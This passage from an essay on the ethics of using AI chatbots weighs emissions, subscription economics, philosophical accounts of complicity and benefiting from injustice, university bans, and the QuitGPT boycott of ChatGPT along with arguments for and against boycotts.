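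AI follows this pattern even better than he thinks. He estimates that it caused about 30 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, or 0.07% of the world's total. By his own figure of 0.28 grams per prompt, a hundred prompts a day also make up about 0.07% of an average American's daily emissions. He mistakenly says they add about 0.007% to a person's emissions, and then explains why the world's share is ten times larger.

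The argument is sound as advice about priorities. Masley notes that only 23% of Americans say they have thought a lot about climate change. A campaign that gets one chance to reach the rest wastes it by talking about chatbots instead of power grids or flights. He also worries that people who give up something trivial will replace it with something worse.

Small savings still have some value, because the damage depends on the tonnes emitted, while a share of the total only measures how an activity ranks against others. At $200 a tonne, 30 million tonnes do $6 billion of damage a year, whatever else the world emits. A person who could avoid their part of that without giving anything up would have a very slight reason to do so. The rule about equal shares also fails when a few people do most of an activity. Hausfather's agents add about 2% to an average American's emissions, which would move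 them a long way up the list by Masley's own method.

Masley goes further and says that a person's emissions "will, on their own, literally never matter for the climate", even if that person flew by private jet every day. This can't be right if the rest of his case is. He praises an imaginary campaigner, Kate, who joins 499 others to keep a nuclear plant open and prevents 70,000 tonnes of emissions as her share. That is less than two millionths of what the world emits in a year, and nobody would notice it in the weather either. Kate's work is worth more than giving up chatbots because each tonne counts for about the same, which is Broome's view. (Her share is also a doubtful measure. Kagan objects to dividing a result among the people who brought it about, because if 499 campaigners would have been enough, Kate made no difference.)

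### Do subscriptions lose money?

Bowman has a different reason for thinking that a subscriber does no harm. He suggests that if most subscriptions lose money, a boycott might even leave the companies better off. His argument combines three claims, and the accounts from 2026 have different implications for each.

The claim that individual subscribers lose Anthropic money is sometimes true. If the company's average of $15 of computing per $100 of revenue applied to every customer, a $20 monthly fee would cover the computing for about $133 of requests at the prices businesses pay. Couch's median day of coding costs $17.50 at those prices, so on a $20 plan he would start losing the company money on his eighth working day, if the plan let him use that much. Someone who asks ten questions a day would use far less than the fee covers. Subscribers may well use more computing per dollar than businesses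 do, but their figure would have to be several times $15 before the ordinary subscriber lost Anthropic money.

Customers can support AI companies financially even though the companies lose money overall. Most of Anthropic's revenue goes on computing for future models. A bakery that profits on every loaf but spends more than that profit on new shops will report a loss, yet its customers are still helping to pay for the shops. Bowman's conclusion would follow only if the companies lost money on serving their customers.

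The third claim is that investors would pay anyway. A commenter in *How should one feel morally about using chatbots?*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it could sell a billion dollars' worth of shares. The commenter says a $20 subscription slightly raises what buyers will pay for those shares, which leaves existing owners with a slightly larger part of the company but doesn't change what it can build. Another commenter replies that, for an individual consumer, "that's all the leverage you have".

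When money is plentiful, the first commenter is probably right, and *r* is close to zero. But OpenAI has had trouble raising money since its revenue stopped growing, which suggests that investors judge these companies by their customers. At Anthropic's valuation of about 22 times its revenue, a $240 subscription supports about $5,300 of market value. Even a customer who costs more than they pay may therefore help a company raise money. Bowman concedes something similar about usage statistics.

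A worldwide boycott would hurt the industry quickly, although Bowman thinks it would leave the industry just as powerful. Without customers, OpenAI would lose about $50 billion a year on top of the $45 billion in cash it already expects to use up in 2026. Its $130 billion would last less than a year and a half. Anthropic's $147 billion would have to cover $70 billion of commitments within twelve months. Google and Microsoft would survive because they have other businesses, but investors would stop paying for data centres that nobody wanted to use.

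This matters more for Bowman than for most people, because he thinks that no pleasure makes up for a harm, however small. He can therefore allow paid subscriptions only if they do no harm, and his principles seem to forbid a subscription that has even a slight chance of causing it. But he also holds that people are responsible only for consequences they can reasonably foresee, and he could argue that tipping a decision about a data centre, at a chance of one in four million, is not one of them.

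## Can use be wrong even if it makes no difference?

Even if one subscription does so little expected harm that almost any benefit outweighs it, many people would still feel that the subscriber takes part in something wrong. Similarly, a looter can't excuse himself by saying that other looters would have emptied the shop by morning anyway. Philosophers explain his guilt in two main ways, which differ on whether a company's customers are guilty too.

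### Joining in

Christopher Kutz bases complicity on what people intend. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese, they are having a picnic together because each is shopping for the picnic. According to Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". His main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, in which no single crew affected how much of the city burned. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains that the airmen still have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa doesn't have.

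People can't avoid responsibility by describing their own part narrowly. Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist who does university laboratory research that the US Defense Department funds and may use for weapons. She can say that she only works in the lab, but her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people can deceive themselves without discomfort. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the organisation's rules and aims. On either view, an engineer at an AI company can hardly say that its military contracts are another department's business.

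Kutz's account is harder to apply to customers. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) imagines Carla, who finds a beautiful dress in a chain store and learns that child slaves made it. To be complicit on Kutz's account, she would have to share the company's goal and buy the dress to further it, but she just wants a dress. Some philosophers suggest that she joins the other customers in signalling demand, but Katz replies that shoppers rarely have other shoppers in mind. Kutz (2010) accepts a similar limit in *Problematic Accountability*, where he writes that individual polluters, unlike the bombers, don't intend to take part in a collective act, so the usual basis for his principle is missing.

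Somebody who pays for ChatGPT to plan a holiday is like Carla. She wouldn't mind if OpenAI gave up its aims of making money and building more powerful models after her trip. An enthusiast who subscribes because he wants OpenAI to win, and reports faults to help it improve, shares its purpose. By Kutz's reasoning about Miriam, he can't then limit his accountability to the parts of the project he likes. Francis's thesis on personal emissions extends this kind of accountability to people who identify with what a group does and see themselves as taking part. That might cover some keen users, but it leaves out most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe.

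### Helping a little

*On complicity and compromise*, by Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a full wrongdoer. People whose involvement has no causal role, such as someone who pardons a crime that is wholly in the past, are less than complicit. On this definition, a person who starts paying for Claude today can't be complicit in Anthropic's book downloads of 2021 and 2022, though she may be complicit in what the company does next.

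On this account complicity comes in degrees. Reagle, in *What is complicity?*, summarises the factors that determine how much blame an accomplice deserves:

- Badness: how wrong the main act is.
- Responsibility: how freely the accomplice acted, and how much they knew about the wrong and their part in it.
- Contribution: how central and how close to the wrong their part was, and whether they could reverse it.
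- Shared purpose: how far their aims overlap with the wrongdoer's.

Lepora and Goodin measure blame by multiplying how bad a wrong is by how much a person contributed to it, so someone who played a tiny part in a terrible wrong may deserve little blame. Someone who isn't responsible for their part deserves none. For example, a bank teller whom a robber forces to help is complicit but not blameworthy. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes a contribution worse but isn't necessary for blame, so Carla could be to blame even though she cares nothing for the company's profits.

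Katz argues that an act can contribute to an outcome without changing it. Suppose ten thousand strangers hit a man with rocks at the same moment, when ten rocks would have killed him. Nobody's rock was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody helped to kill him. Similarly, if a motion needs three votes and gets four, each of the four voters helped to pass it. Now suppose the chain would drop the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, and a million do. Carla's purchase makes no difference, but it is still one of the purchases that keep the dresses on sale. The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks that accomplices do make a difference, through the people they help.

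Katz's argument makes ordinary customers complicit, but only very slightly. A subscription is a tiny part of OpenAI's revenue, and several decisions separate it from a moderator in Nairobi whom a contractor hired for three months. Katz compares such small contributions to the tiny risk of killing someone by lighting a gas oven. Whether they are acceptable then depends on what the buyer would give up by refusing. If a dress from well-treated workers costs the same, Carla should buy that one. If it costs three times as much, and she is on a low income and needs it for her daughter's first day at school, the cheaper dress may be acceptable. If she can easily afford the better one, Katz leans towards saying that she should pay, but isn't certain. By that standard, a person who generates joke pictures has a weaker justification than Hong, who needed a model to follow an essay in English.

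### Keeping the proceeds

A person who runs Meta's Llama on an old laptop pays Meta nothing, and the model was finished before she downloaded it. Katz describes someone in a similar position, who refuses to buy the dress but takes a discarded one from the bin behind the shop. Neither contributes much, if anything, to the wrong, but the laptop user still benefits from books that Meta took from a pirate collection.

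Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, argues that benefiting from an injustice can create a duty even for someone who never chose the benefit. He adapts a case by Robert Fullinwider, in which a man pays to have his driveway resurfaced and an enemy tricks the workers into resurfacing a neighbour's instead. Fullinwider thinks the neighbour owes nothing. Butt supposes that the work cost £500 and that the neighbour would happily have paid £200 for it. He thinks the enemy should normally be the first to pay, but if the enemy has disappeared, the neighbour should pay £200, because he can't sincerely condemn the trick and keep what he gained from it while the victim goes without. The neighbour doesn't have to pay so much that the trick leaves him worse off.

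AI users have less excuse than the neighbour, because they choose the benefit. Even Fullinwider thought that someone who knowingly and willingly benefits from a wrong might be less than innocent. Goodin and Pasternak, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, go further and argue that people who couldn't have avoided a benefit may still do wrong by intending to profit from the injustice. Sticker has a similar worry about users who benefit from the treatment of data workers.

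Under Butt's limit, the laptop user gains next to nothing from the piracy itself, because she would have almost the same model if Meta had bought the books. But a large part of her benefit may depend on the lack of consent, since a model that Meta had trained only on work whose authors agreed might have been much worse. If training without consent was wrong, Butt's argument suggests that she owes the authors something, though not that she must delete the model.

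Barry and Wiens (2014) defend a narrower duty, under which innocent beneficiaries owe the victims something only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. A user who has a model summarise her own meeting notes doesn't prolong any novelist's loss, but she might if she uses it to write a cheap thriller and sells the book.

This seems the right place to draw the line for past wrongs. Almost everyone benefits from some old injustice, so a duty to give up all such benefits would leave everyone with little. The duty Butt proposes is more plausible because it requires repayment only up to the amount gained, but no user could work out how much they owe to which author.

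### "What if everyone did that?"

One way to take this question is as a prediction. If all eight billion people sent a chatbot ten messages a day, at Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh each, they would use about 18 TWh a year, or 0.06% of the world's electricity, so light use easily passes this test. Hausfather's use fails it, because if everyone ran agents as heavily as he does, they would use about 8,800 TWh a year, almost a third of the world's electricity.

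An act isn't wrong just because it would be harmful if everyone did it. If everyone became a dentist, there would be no food, but dentistry isn't wrong. Few people want to run agents for hours a day, so it is fairer to ask what would happen if everyone with a similar reason did the same. For a climate scientist analysing large datasets, the answer is much less alarming.

Use can also be wrong because of the principle a person acts on, as in Kant's ethics. A user who says "my $20 makes no difference, so I may spend it as I like" relies on an excuse that every other customer could use, and if it were valid, nobody could object to anything that a large crowd does. AI companies could use the same excuse. If OpenAI can't defend a military contract by saying that another supplier would have taken it, a subscriber can't defend a subscription by saying that OpenAI would have got the money from somebody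 else.

Someone like Hong could appeal to a better principle, that people may use a model to read authors whose language they can't follow well, and everyone could act on it. But a clever person can write a principle narrow enough to fit almost anything. The test is useful for exposing a bad excuse but can't establish how bad the act is.

### Integrity and approval

Katz thinks even a very slight accomplice has other reasons to refuse. One is her own integrity. He cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on why an organisation might sell its shares in a wicked company though the sale will have little effect on it: holding them makes the organisation part of something that conflicts with its values. Katz also borrows Julia Driver's worry that people who get used to making small contributions to wrongs may become indifferent to larger ones.

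His other reason is respect for the victims. He imagines a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who plainly plans to stab people. Even if the man never uses it, the sale shows how little the possible victims mattered to the shopkeeper. Katz argues that a tiny contribution can show a little of the same disregard, whether or not anybody finds out. He regards this as closer to an offence against the victims than to a clear moral wrong.

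An illustrator might sign an open letter against AI and then privately use a chatbot to chase unpaid invoices. If the letter was against companies replacing illustrators with image generators, she has done nothing inconsistent. But if it was against training on people's work without consent, she is relying on something she asked others to reject, and her colleagues would have reason to feel let down, even though her chatbot use makes no illustrator poorer.

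Her reason to stop comes from her own beliefs, so it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the training was fair. Katz can answer that everyone ought to condemn slavery, whatever they believe. That answer works for Carla's dress, but it is harder to claim that everyone ought to condemn training on copyrighted books, because reasonable people disagree about it.

Whether using a model signals approval depends on who is watching and what the user tells them. Bowman argues openly against the industry, so his colleagues are unlikely to take his use of its models as praise. But an executive who announces that the whole firm is moving to Claude can't qualify that message with a private reservation.

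### De Fine Licht for and against university bans

Karl de Fine Licht, an ethicist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has defended bans on student use of AI and later argued against them. De Fine Licht (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, argues that a university may ban student use if two conditions hold. Staff, students and administrators must support the ban after a reasonable process, and the university must be short of resources. His argument has four premises:

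1. Universities have strong moral reasons not to compromise students' learning and well-being unnecessarily.
2. They have strong moral reasons not to take part in or contribute to wrongs.
3. Unrestricted use of generative AI unnecessarily compromises learning and well-being.
4. Unrestricted use makes universities contribute to wrongs.

For the third premise, he argues that teachers who don't understand the tools can't help students use them well, and that overworked staff have no time to learn. Students may also engage with their subjects superficially, or work alone with a chatbot instead of with each other. For the fourth, he cites energy use, the low pay of data workers and, above all, privacy. Students tell a chatbot about their hopes and weaknesses without understanding what a company could do with the information, and those at a poor university will use free versions that offer less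 protection. He doubts that advice to use AI sparingly would work, because convenient tools are hard to stop using.

He also answers several objections. He argues that a ban a university can't fully enforce may still be worth having, since universities forbid ghostwritten essays that they often can't detect, and that students can learn to use AI later if it turns out to matter in their jobs. He thinks the strongest objection is that teachers under a ban have less reason to learn about AI, and so will design courses that make cheating easier.

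A year later, de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, re-examines his own case and finds that a single university adds very little to the harms. Companies train models for everyone, so they would train them without this university's students. The university's effect on the climate is practically zero, even when measured as expected harm, and it could pay to offset its emissions, though he allows that students' use might affect water consumption. A ban might not even reduce use, because some students would use AI in secret, the poorest with the least privacy. He thinks a permissive policy at Harvard or MIT would be more likely to encourage other universities than one at a less famous institution.

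He also considers the view that taking part is wrong regardless of its effects, perhaps because it symbolically endorses the wrong. He replies that AI doesn't require bad pay or dirty power, and that companies can improve both. Tools that other developers build on open-weight models are also further removed from the original wrong. He says that what would happen if every university did the same depends on what they do. There would be nothing wrong with every university teaching students to use AI responsibly, looking for licences from better suppliers and pressing the industry to improve. Even if a university had a strong moral reason to ban AI, its duty to its students might be equally strong, leaving it with a genuine dilemma.

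De Fine Licht's 2024 and 2025 articles conflict less than they seem to. In 2025 he proposes that universities deal with the privacy problem by providing licensed tools, but the university he had in mind in 2024 couldn't afford them. He did change his mind about emissions and working conditions, which he no longer thinks give a single university strong reason for a ban.

His alternative of pressing for better practice suits an institution that actually does it, but he admits that many universities will probably fall short. He thinks universities have unusual influence because AI companies want to recruit their graduates. An ordinary subscriber has no comparable influence. Non-users can also apply pressure. A university that won't sign a contract until the supplier publishes what its data workers earn has more bargaining power than one that has already signed. OpenAI strengthened the limits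 in its Pentagon contract within days, while some of its customers were leaving.

### Would the same reasoning ban computers?

De Fine Licht's last argument is that requiring universities to ban AI to avoid complicity would have an absurd result. Mines and factories that make parts for computers, phones and servers often exploit workers and damage the environment, so a university would have to ban computers too, and then it couldn't function. In a blog post, *Should Universities Restrict Generative AI?*, de Fine Licht concludes that nobody can avoid all complicity and that universities have to act responsibly within imperfect systems.

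This works against anyone who thinks that any connection to a serious wrong makes a product off limits. It doesn't work against a critic who thinks the connection gives only a pro tanto reason against using the product, one that can be outweighed. She can say that there is also a reason not to use computers, but that a university's need for them outweighs it. De Fine Licht's formal argument concludes only that the university has a strong pro tanto reason to restrict AI. The absurd result follows only if he treats this as a reason the university must act on.

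The reductio also can't show that using AI is acceptable. De Fine Licht made this point himself in 2024, when he mentioned computers and phones and added that the difficulty of doing right in one area doesn't excuse doing wrong in another. The blogger at ionathan.ch, who refuses AI but not chocolate, may have reason to give up chocolate too.

A critic who refuses AI but keeps her laptop should be able to name a difference between them. She might say that AI is easier to give up, newer, or worse.

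If she says AI is easier to give up than computers, she has to show that refusing it is less of a burden, and for many people it is. Half of American adults never use chatbots, while hardly anyone can study or hold an office job without a computer. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, an article on Kantian ethics, describes how bad institutions can leave people without any innocent choice, and the need for computers comes close to such a case. But she then has to apply the same rule to everything else that is easy to give up. Someone who refuses ChatGPT because it is a luxury, but replaces a working phone every two years, isn't following her own rule. The argument is also weaker for people who depend on AI, such as Hong.

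A new wrong is no worse than an old one, so a critic who appeals to AI's newness has to show that refusing now could still change what happens, for instance by stopping universities from designing their courses around AI before anyone has settled how its makers should behave. That argument depends on refusal making a difference, so it can't support someone who thinks use is wrong even if it makes none. It also weakens over time. In 2024 de Fine Licht thought that AI was not yet part of everything, but that once it was, a ban would be as impossible as banning the internet. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users less than two years later.

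To show that AI is worse than a laptop, the critic has to compare one use of each, not the whole AI industry with one laptop. Electricity doesn't help her case much, since a 50-watt laptop uses as much in 43 seconds as one chat message does by Ostrovsky's estimate. The treatment of workers is a serious complaint about both products, and de Fine Licht thought it less distinctive of AI than privacy or energy. Lack of consent is a stronger reason to think AI is worse, since a laptop maker doesn't need millions of writers' work to build a machine that competes with them. So this answer will mainly convince people who already accept something like Goetze's argument. It can also justify refusing one supplier, as with Grok and the turbines at Southaven.

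### Free, paid, required and built-in use

How much a person's use counts against them depends on what it contributes and how freely they chose it.

| Kind of use | What the AI company gets | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Paid subscription | Money, a record of use and often data | Usually complete |
| Free account | A record of use and often data, at some cost in computing | Usually complete |
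| Required by an employer | The employer's money and a record of use, but usually no training data | Limited |
| Built into another product | Part of the product's price, and sometimes a record of use | Depends on whether the user knows and can switch it off |

A paying customer contributes more money than a free user, but a free user can supply as much data and evidence of demand. Free use also doesn't avoid the objection to benefiting from work used without consent, because free users benefit too.

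An employee who must use AI is more like the bank teller. Bowman says that mere use certainly isn't unethical for someone without a choice. Most employees are pressured rather than forced, so they bear less responsibility, but still some. If a hospital requires a nurse to dictate her notes to Copilot, she might lose her job by refusing, and the managers who chose the system bear most of the responsibility. She also shares the hospital's purpose of treating patients and has no part in Microsoft's, whereas Miriam does research that the Defense Department wanted done. If the nurse also uses the account for her private letters, that is her own choice.

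When AI is built into other products, a user's complicity depends largely on what she knows. In Katz's example, Carla buys from a website that promises fair-trade dresses but secretly resells the chain's. She isn't complicit until she learns the truth and keeps buying. Someone whose search engine starts adding AI answers is in a similar position at first. Once she knows, she can switch the feature off, as Boots does, if the settings allow it. If they don't, the engine has already used the electricity by the time she sees the answer, so reading it doesn't increase the amount used.

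Payment is harder to avoid. Katz accepts that buying even an ethically made item from the chain may help support its wrongdoing, because the money goes to the same company. Office software bundled with Copilot raises the same problem. A customer who pays for it every month but never opens Copilot may do more for Microsoft's AI business than a free ChatGPT user does for OpenAI's.

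## What can a person who accepts the objections do?

A person who accepts some of these objections can stop using the models, use them less, stop paying for them, switch suppliers, donate to make up for the harm, or join others in pressuring companies and governments. The best choice depends on which harm worries them.

| Option | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI | The user's emissions, payments, data and approval | Harm already done, and AI inside other products |
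| Use it less | Emissions from agents, and payments if the company charges by use | A flat monthly fee |
| Stop paying | Revenue from subscriptions | Data, the record of use and income from adverts |
| Change supplier | Harms that one company does more than others | Harms that all suppliers share |
| Donate | Emissions, and some other harms | The lack of consent |
| Organise | Harmful conduct by companies, if it succeeds | Everything, if it fails |

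Using AI less matters mainly for people who run agents. If Hausfather could save the 60% that Vartziotis and colleagues estimated for their engineer, his emissions would fall from about 370 kg a year to 150 kg. Someone who sends ten chat messages a day and halves that number saves about a third of a kilogram a year, less than they would save by driving one mile less.

A customer who stops paying, or moves to a cheaper plan, can still bring in money for the company. Muppidi of The Information reports that OpenAI expects tens of millions of subscribers to move from its $20 plan to a cheaper one with adverts, and hopes to earn more that way.

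Someone who objects only to funding the companies can use a local model on a computer they already own, but anyone who thinks it wrong to benefit at all from work that developers took without consent would have to avoid AI models altogether.

### Choosing a different chatbot

Ethical Consumer's *Ethical AI Companies* rates 12 chatbots and advises people to use them less. The British organisation has researched companies' conduct since 1989 and gives scores out of 100. Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, and Thaura, founded by two Syrian brothers, get full marks for digital privacy. Le Chat, from the French developer Mistral, gets 40, while Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and SpaceX get zero. Most of the companies also score zero for their military connections, though Claude gets 10. Only Thaura states clearly that it refuses all military work. No company scores more than 20 on climate.

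The privacy score is useful because it covers things a user can change by switching, such as whether the company trains on chats, stores them or can read them. The military score is less useful for judging harm because it can't measure how many people a contract hurts, or how much one more customer helps the company fulfil it. Any objection to how developers trained an open-weight model also applies to a small service that runs it.

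The campaigners behind QuitGPT, the boycott of ChatGPT, recommend some of these small services but also Claude and Gemini, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Gemini over military work moves to a company that Ethical Consumer scores at zero on that issue. The switch makes more sense for someone who objects to OpenAI's leaders and their political donations, as QuitGPT did when it began.

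### QuitGPT's numbers

The campaign started in January 2026. Its organisers told the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, in *Raving Against the Machine*, that they acted after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions to MAGA Inc, a group that supports President Trump. Ethical Consumer puts the gift at $25 million. The organisers' first Instagram post got 20 million views, and Futurism reported over 700,000 supporters before OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal at the end of February. The claimed total rose to 1.5 million within days, 2.5 million soon after and more than four million by April.

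The boycott's figure of 2.5 million includes people who only shared news of it, as well as people who cancelled or pledged to stop, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. By June the campaign said on its website that it based its estimate on signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026). Even if all 2.5 million had been weekly users who left for good, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

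The best-known evidence of an effect comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before, but doesn't give the number. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, yet were only 2% below the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday. In The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026), a QuitGPT spokesperson said nobody could tell exactly whether the campaign had contributed to the uninstalls.

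Claude gained from the dispute. It rose from 124th in Apple's American app store in late January to first on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its downloads had already jumped by 37% on the Friday, when Anthropic's refusal was the main news, so some people were probably drawn to Anthropic rather than leaving OpenAI. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

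### Did ChatGPT recover?

ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing. On 27 February it had about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying consumers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). It had 1.2 billion weekly users in December and more than 100 million subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

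The December subscriber total includes business plans and the February one doesn't, so comparing them can't establish that the number of paying consumers doubled. The totals are also a poor test of the boycott because OpenAI now sells a cheaper plan. At the start of the year it forecast that its $8 plan would reach 112 million subscribers while its $20 plan lost 80% of its subscribers. OpenAI could therefore lose many $20 customers, to the boycott or for any other reason, and still report record numbers.

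OpenAI did miss its revenue target for the first quarter and worried about how many subscribers were leaving. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* attributes the miss mainly to the growth of Gemini and to Anthropic's success with programmers and businesses. ChatGPT's web traffic peaked in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026), three months before the campaign began.

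The organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations and reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org had not verified either figure, and OpenAI has no public share price that could show such a fall. If 200,000 subscribers had each been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year, or 0.2% of the $24 billion a year it was earning in late March, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Common Dreams quotes the organisers as hoping to "push OpenAI over the edge", which they did not do.

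### Did it change the Pentagon contract?

OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms of its contract by 2 March, too soon for cancellations to have had much effect on its finances. The organisers say Altman admitted to staff that he had handled the deal badly, and they credit public and employee pressure. But lawyers, journalists and OpenAI's own researchers were criticising the same terms that weekend, and no public evidence separates the boycott's effect from theirs. The boycott probably helped, mainly by adding to the criticism.

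The campaign wants OpenAI's executives to stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs. It also wants the company to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The amendment partly met the surveillance demand, but OpenAI kept the contract, and Altman and Brockman both donated to AI super PACs before the November elections.

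### When do boycotts work?

The historian Rutger Bregman, who has studied the major consumer boycotts, supports QuitGPT. In *Quit ChatGPT*, Bregman (2026) argues that users can bring the product down, and the organisers quote his rule that the most effective boycotts are "narrow" and easy. QuitGPT fits the rule well because it targets one product that people can replace in seconds.

Research on boycotts suggests that publicity often matters more than lost sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, and found that a company was more likely to concede when the boycott drew a lot of media coverage and the company's reputation was already declining. That would explain how a campaign that cost OpenAI perhaps 0.2% of its revenue could still have influenced it. Public one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on the day of the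 uninstalls.

Campaigners began boycotting Nestlé in 1977 over its marketing of baby formula in poor countries. They suspended the boycott in 1984, after the company agreed to follow an international code on such marketing. The campaign took seven years, even with a specific demand that Nestlé could meet. By that standard it is too early to call QuitGPT a failure, though meeting its demand about donations would require Brockman and Altman to change their politics, which may be harder than changing a sales practice.

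### Marcus's call for a wider boycott

In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that the leading developers are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the American government has a serious plan for the risks. He fears catastrophes such as a disease designed with AI, a war started by AI-made disinformation, or hacking that destroys vital infrastructure, though he doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity.

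His reason is that language models are unreliable and people are giving them increasing power to act. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, untrustworthy models until they find better methods, and he would end the boycott if they did. He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying it is time to make a deal with China. He describes the boycott as a last resort because he no longer trusts the government to act.

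His argument gives a person who shares his fears a stronger reason to abstain than the electricity or the memory prices do. If a company with $50 billion of revenue creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion, its expected harm is $100 billion a year. A $240 subscription accounts for $480 of that if the danger falls in proportion to revenue, but only $4.80 if a 1% fall in revenue reduces the danger by 0.01% because rivals would carry on regardless. Marcus's proposal reduces that problem by covering every developer, so customers can't simply move to a rival.

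But the wider boycott asks people to give up a whole kind of software, and no company could meet its demands alone, since reliable models may need a scientific advance and a pause would need governments to cooperate. The boycott could still show politicians that many voters want a pause, though a petition would show that while asking less of the people who take part.

### The case against boycotts

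Alice Cecile, a programmer and ecologist, accepts most of the objections to AI, including those about surveillance, exploited workers and lost jobs. But *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (Cecile, 2026) argues that people can't uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it in any way that matters. She thinks these efforts might help but won't work, so critics need to be more ambitious and shape what the technology becomes.

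ChatGPT's growth during 2026 supports her argument about abolition, but a boycott can have smaller aims, such as getting OpenAI to accept a stricter contract. Her argument also doesn't apply to people who refuse to use AI because they don't want to take part in a wrong, whether or not refusing stops it.

Refusers may also lose influence. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why not just boycott LLMs?* compares them with people who left social media for good reasons, which were then no longer heard there. The experience of the blogger at ionathan.ch gives this worry some support. He describes himself as increasingly the odd one out among fellow academics and doubts that he could persuade them. But he also felt he had to explain himself in public because he was in the minority, and refusers who do that are still taking part in the debate.

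In *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing*, Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches information systems at the University of Sydney, argues that customers who leave have no better alternative. He points to Claude's reported use in Venezuela and Iran, Google's and Microsoft's work for armies and intelligence agencies, and Musk's support for the far right. He thinks telling people to unsubscribe shifts the blame from institutions to individuals, and calls ethical consumerism "ineffective at best, harmful at worst". He would rather break up the dominant companies, restrict how they collect data and build public AI systems.

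Ciriello is right that switching between large suppliers does little about the problems they share. But his own example counts against the rest of his argument against boycotts. He admits that the Nestlé boycott changed how companies market formula, yet faults it for leaving world agriculture unequal, which it never aimed to change. People can both cancel a subscription and vote for stronger competition law. Cancelling would do harm only if it made them feel that they had done enough, and he offers no evidence that it does.

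Others point out that people can't avoid AI altogether. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) lists search engines, email, banking, maps and phones among the places it already runs. This rules out a complete boycott, but a person can still decline to pay for a chatbot.

Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the company Verb, complained in October that people who say they oppose data centres and AI are "using it" (TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026)). That is a fair criticism of someone who tells friends to quit AI but secretly keeps using it. But a person can consistently use AI and support limits on it, just as a driver can vote for a congestion charge and still drive to work, because the charge would apply to everyone, while one driver staying at home would hardly reduce traffic.

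### What refusing gives up

The benefits of AI count against abstaining, and some people benefit far more than others. Ethical Consumer, which doesn't promote chatbots, says that live transcription is transforming technology for disabled people. It cites a study in which workers with dyslexia or hearing loss reported higher satisfaction at work, and neurodiverse people may have gained more than their colleagues. Such reports can't show how much of the gain came from frontier models, but a few dollars of expected harm wouldn't outweigh the benefit to a deaf employee of being able to follow a meeting through captions.

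The relevant benefit of a frontier model is how much it improves on the next best tool. A cookbook works as well for a soup recipe, and live captions may need only a small model that runs on a phone. But someone like Hong, who needs a model to follow an argument in English, or someone who has to write a formal complaint to a landlord in a language they learned at 40, gives up much more by refusing than a fluent writer who dislikes drafting emails. A campaign that shamed all use would therefore ask the most of people with the fewest alternatives.

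People can also use the models to oppose these harms. A residents' group might have a week before a public hearing to read 2,000 pages of permit applications for gas turbines. If it pays $20 for a model that helps it find the emissions figures, and the company that makes the model does $10 billion of damage a year on $50 billion of revenue, the expected harm is at most $4. Getting one catalyst properly fitted would do far more good than that. QuitGPT made a similar choice when it recruited supporters on Instagram, which belongs to Meta.

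People can easily abuse this excuse, because almost everybody thinks their work is worthwhile. It holds only if the model makes the work better and the work has a real chance of helping. In *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends the boycott but discloses that his own organisation, OneDay Health, uses an OpenAI model in a tool that supports clinical decisions, with free credits from the company. If the tool prevents wrong diagnoses and a replacement would take months to test, he has good reason to keep it for now, but much less reason to keep a personal subscription.

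### Donating instead

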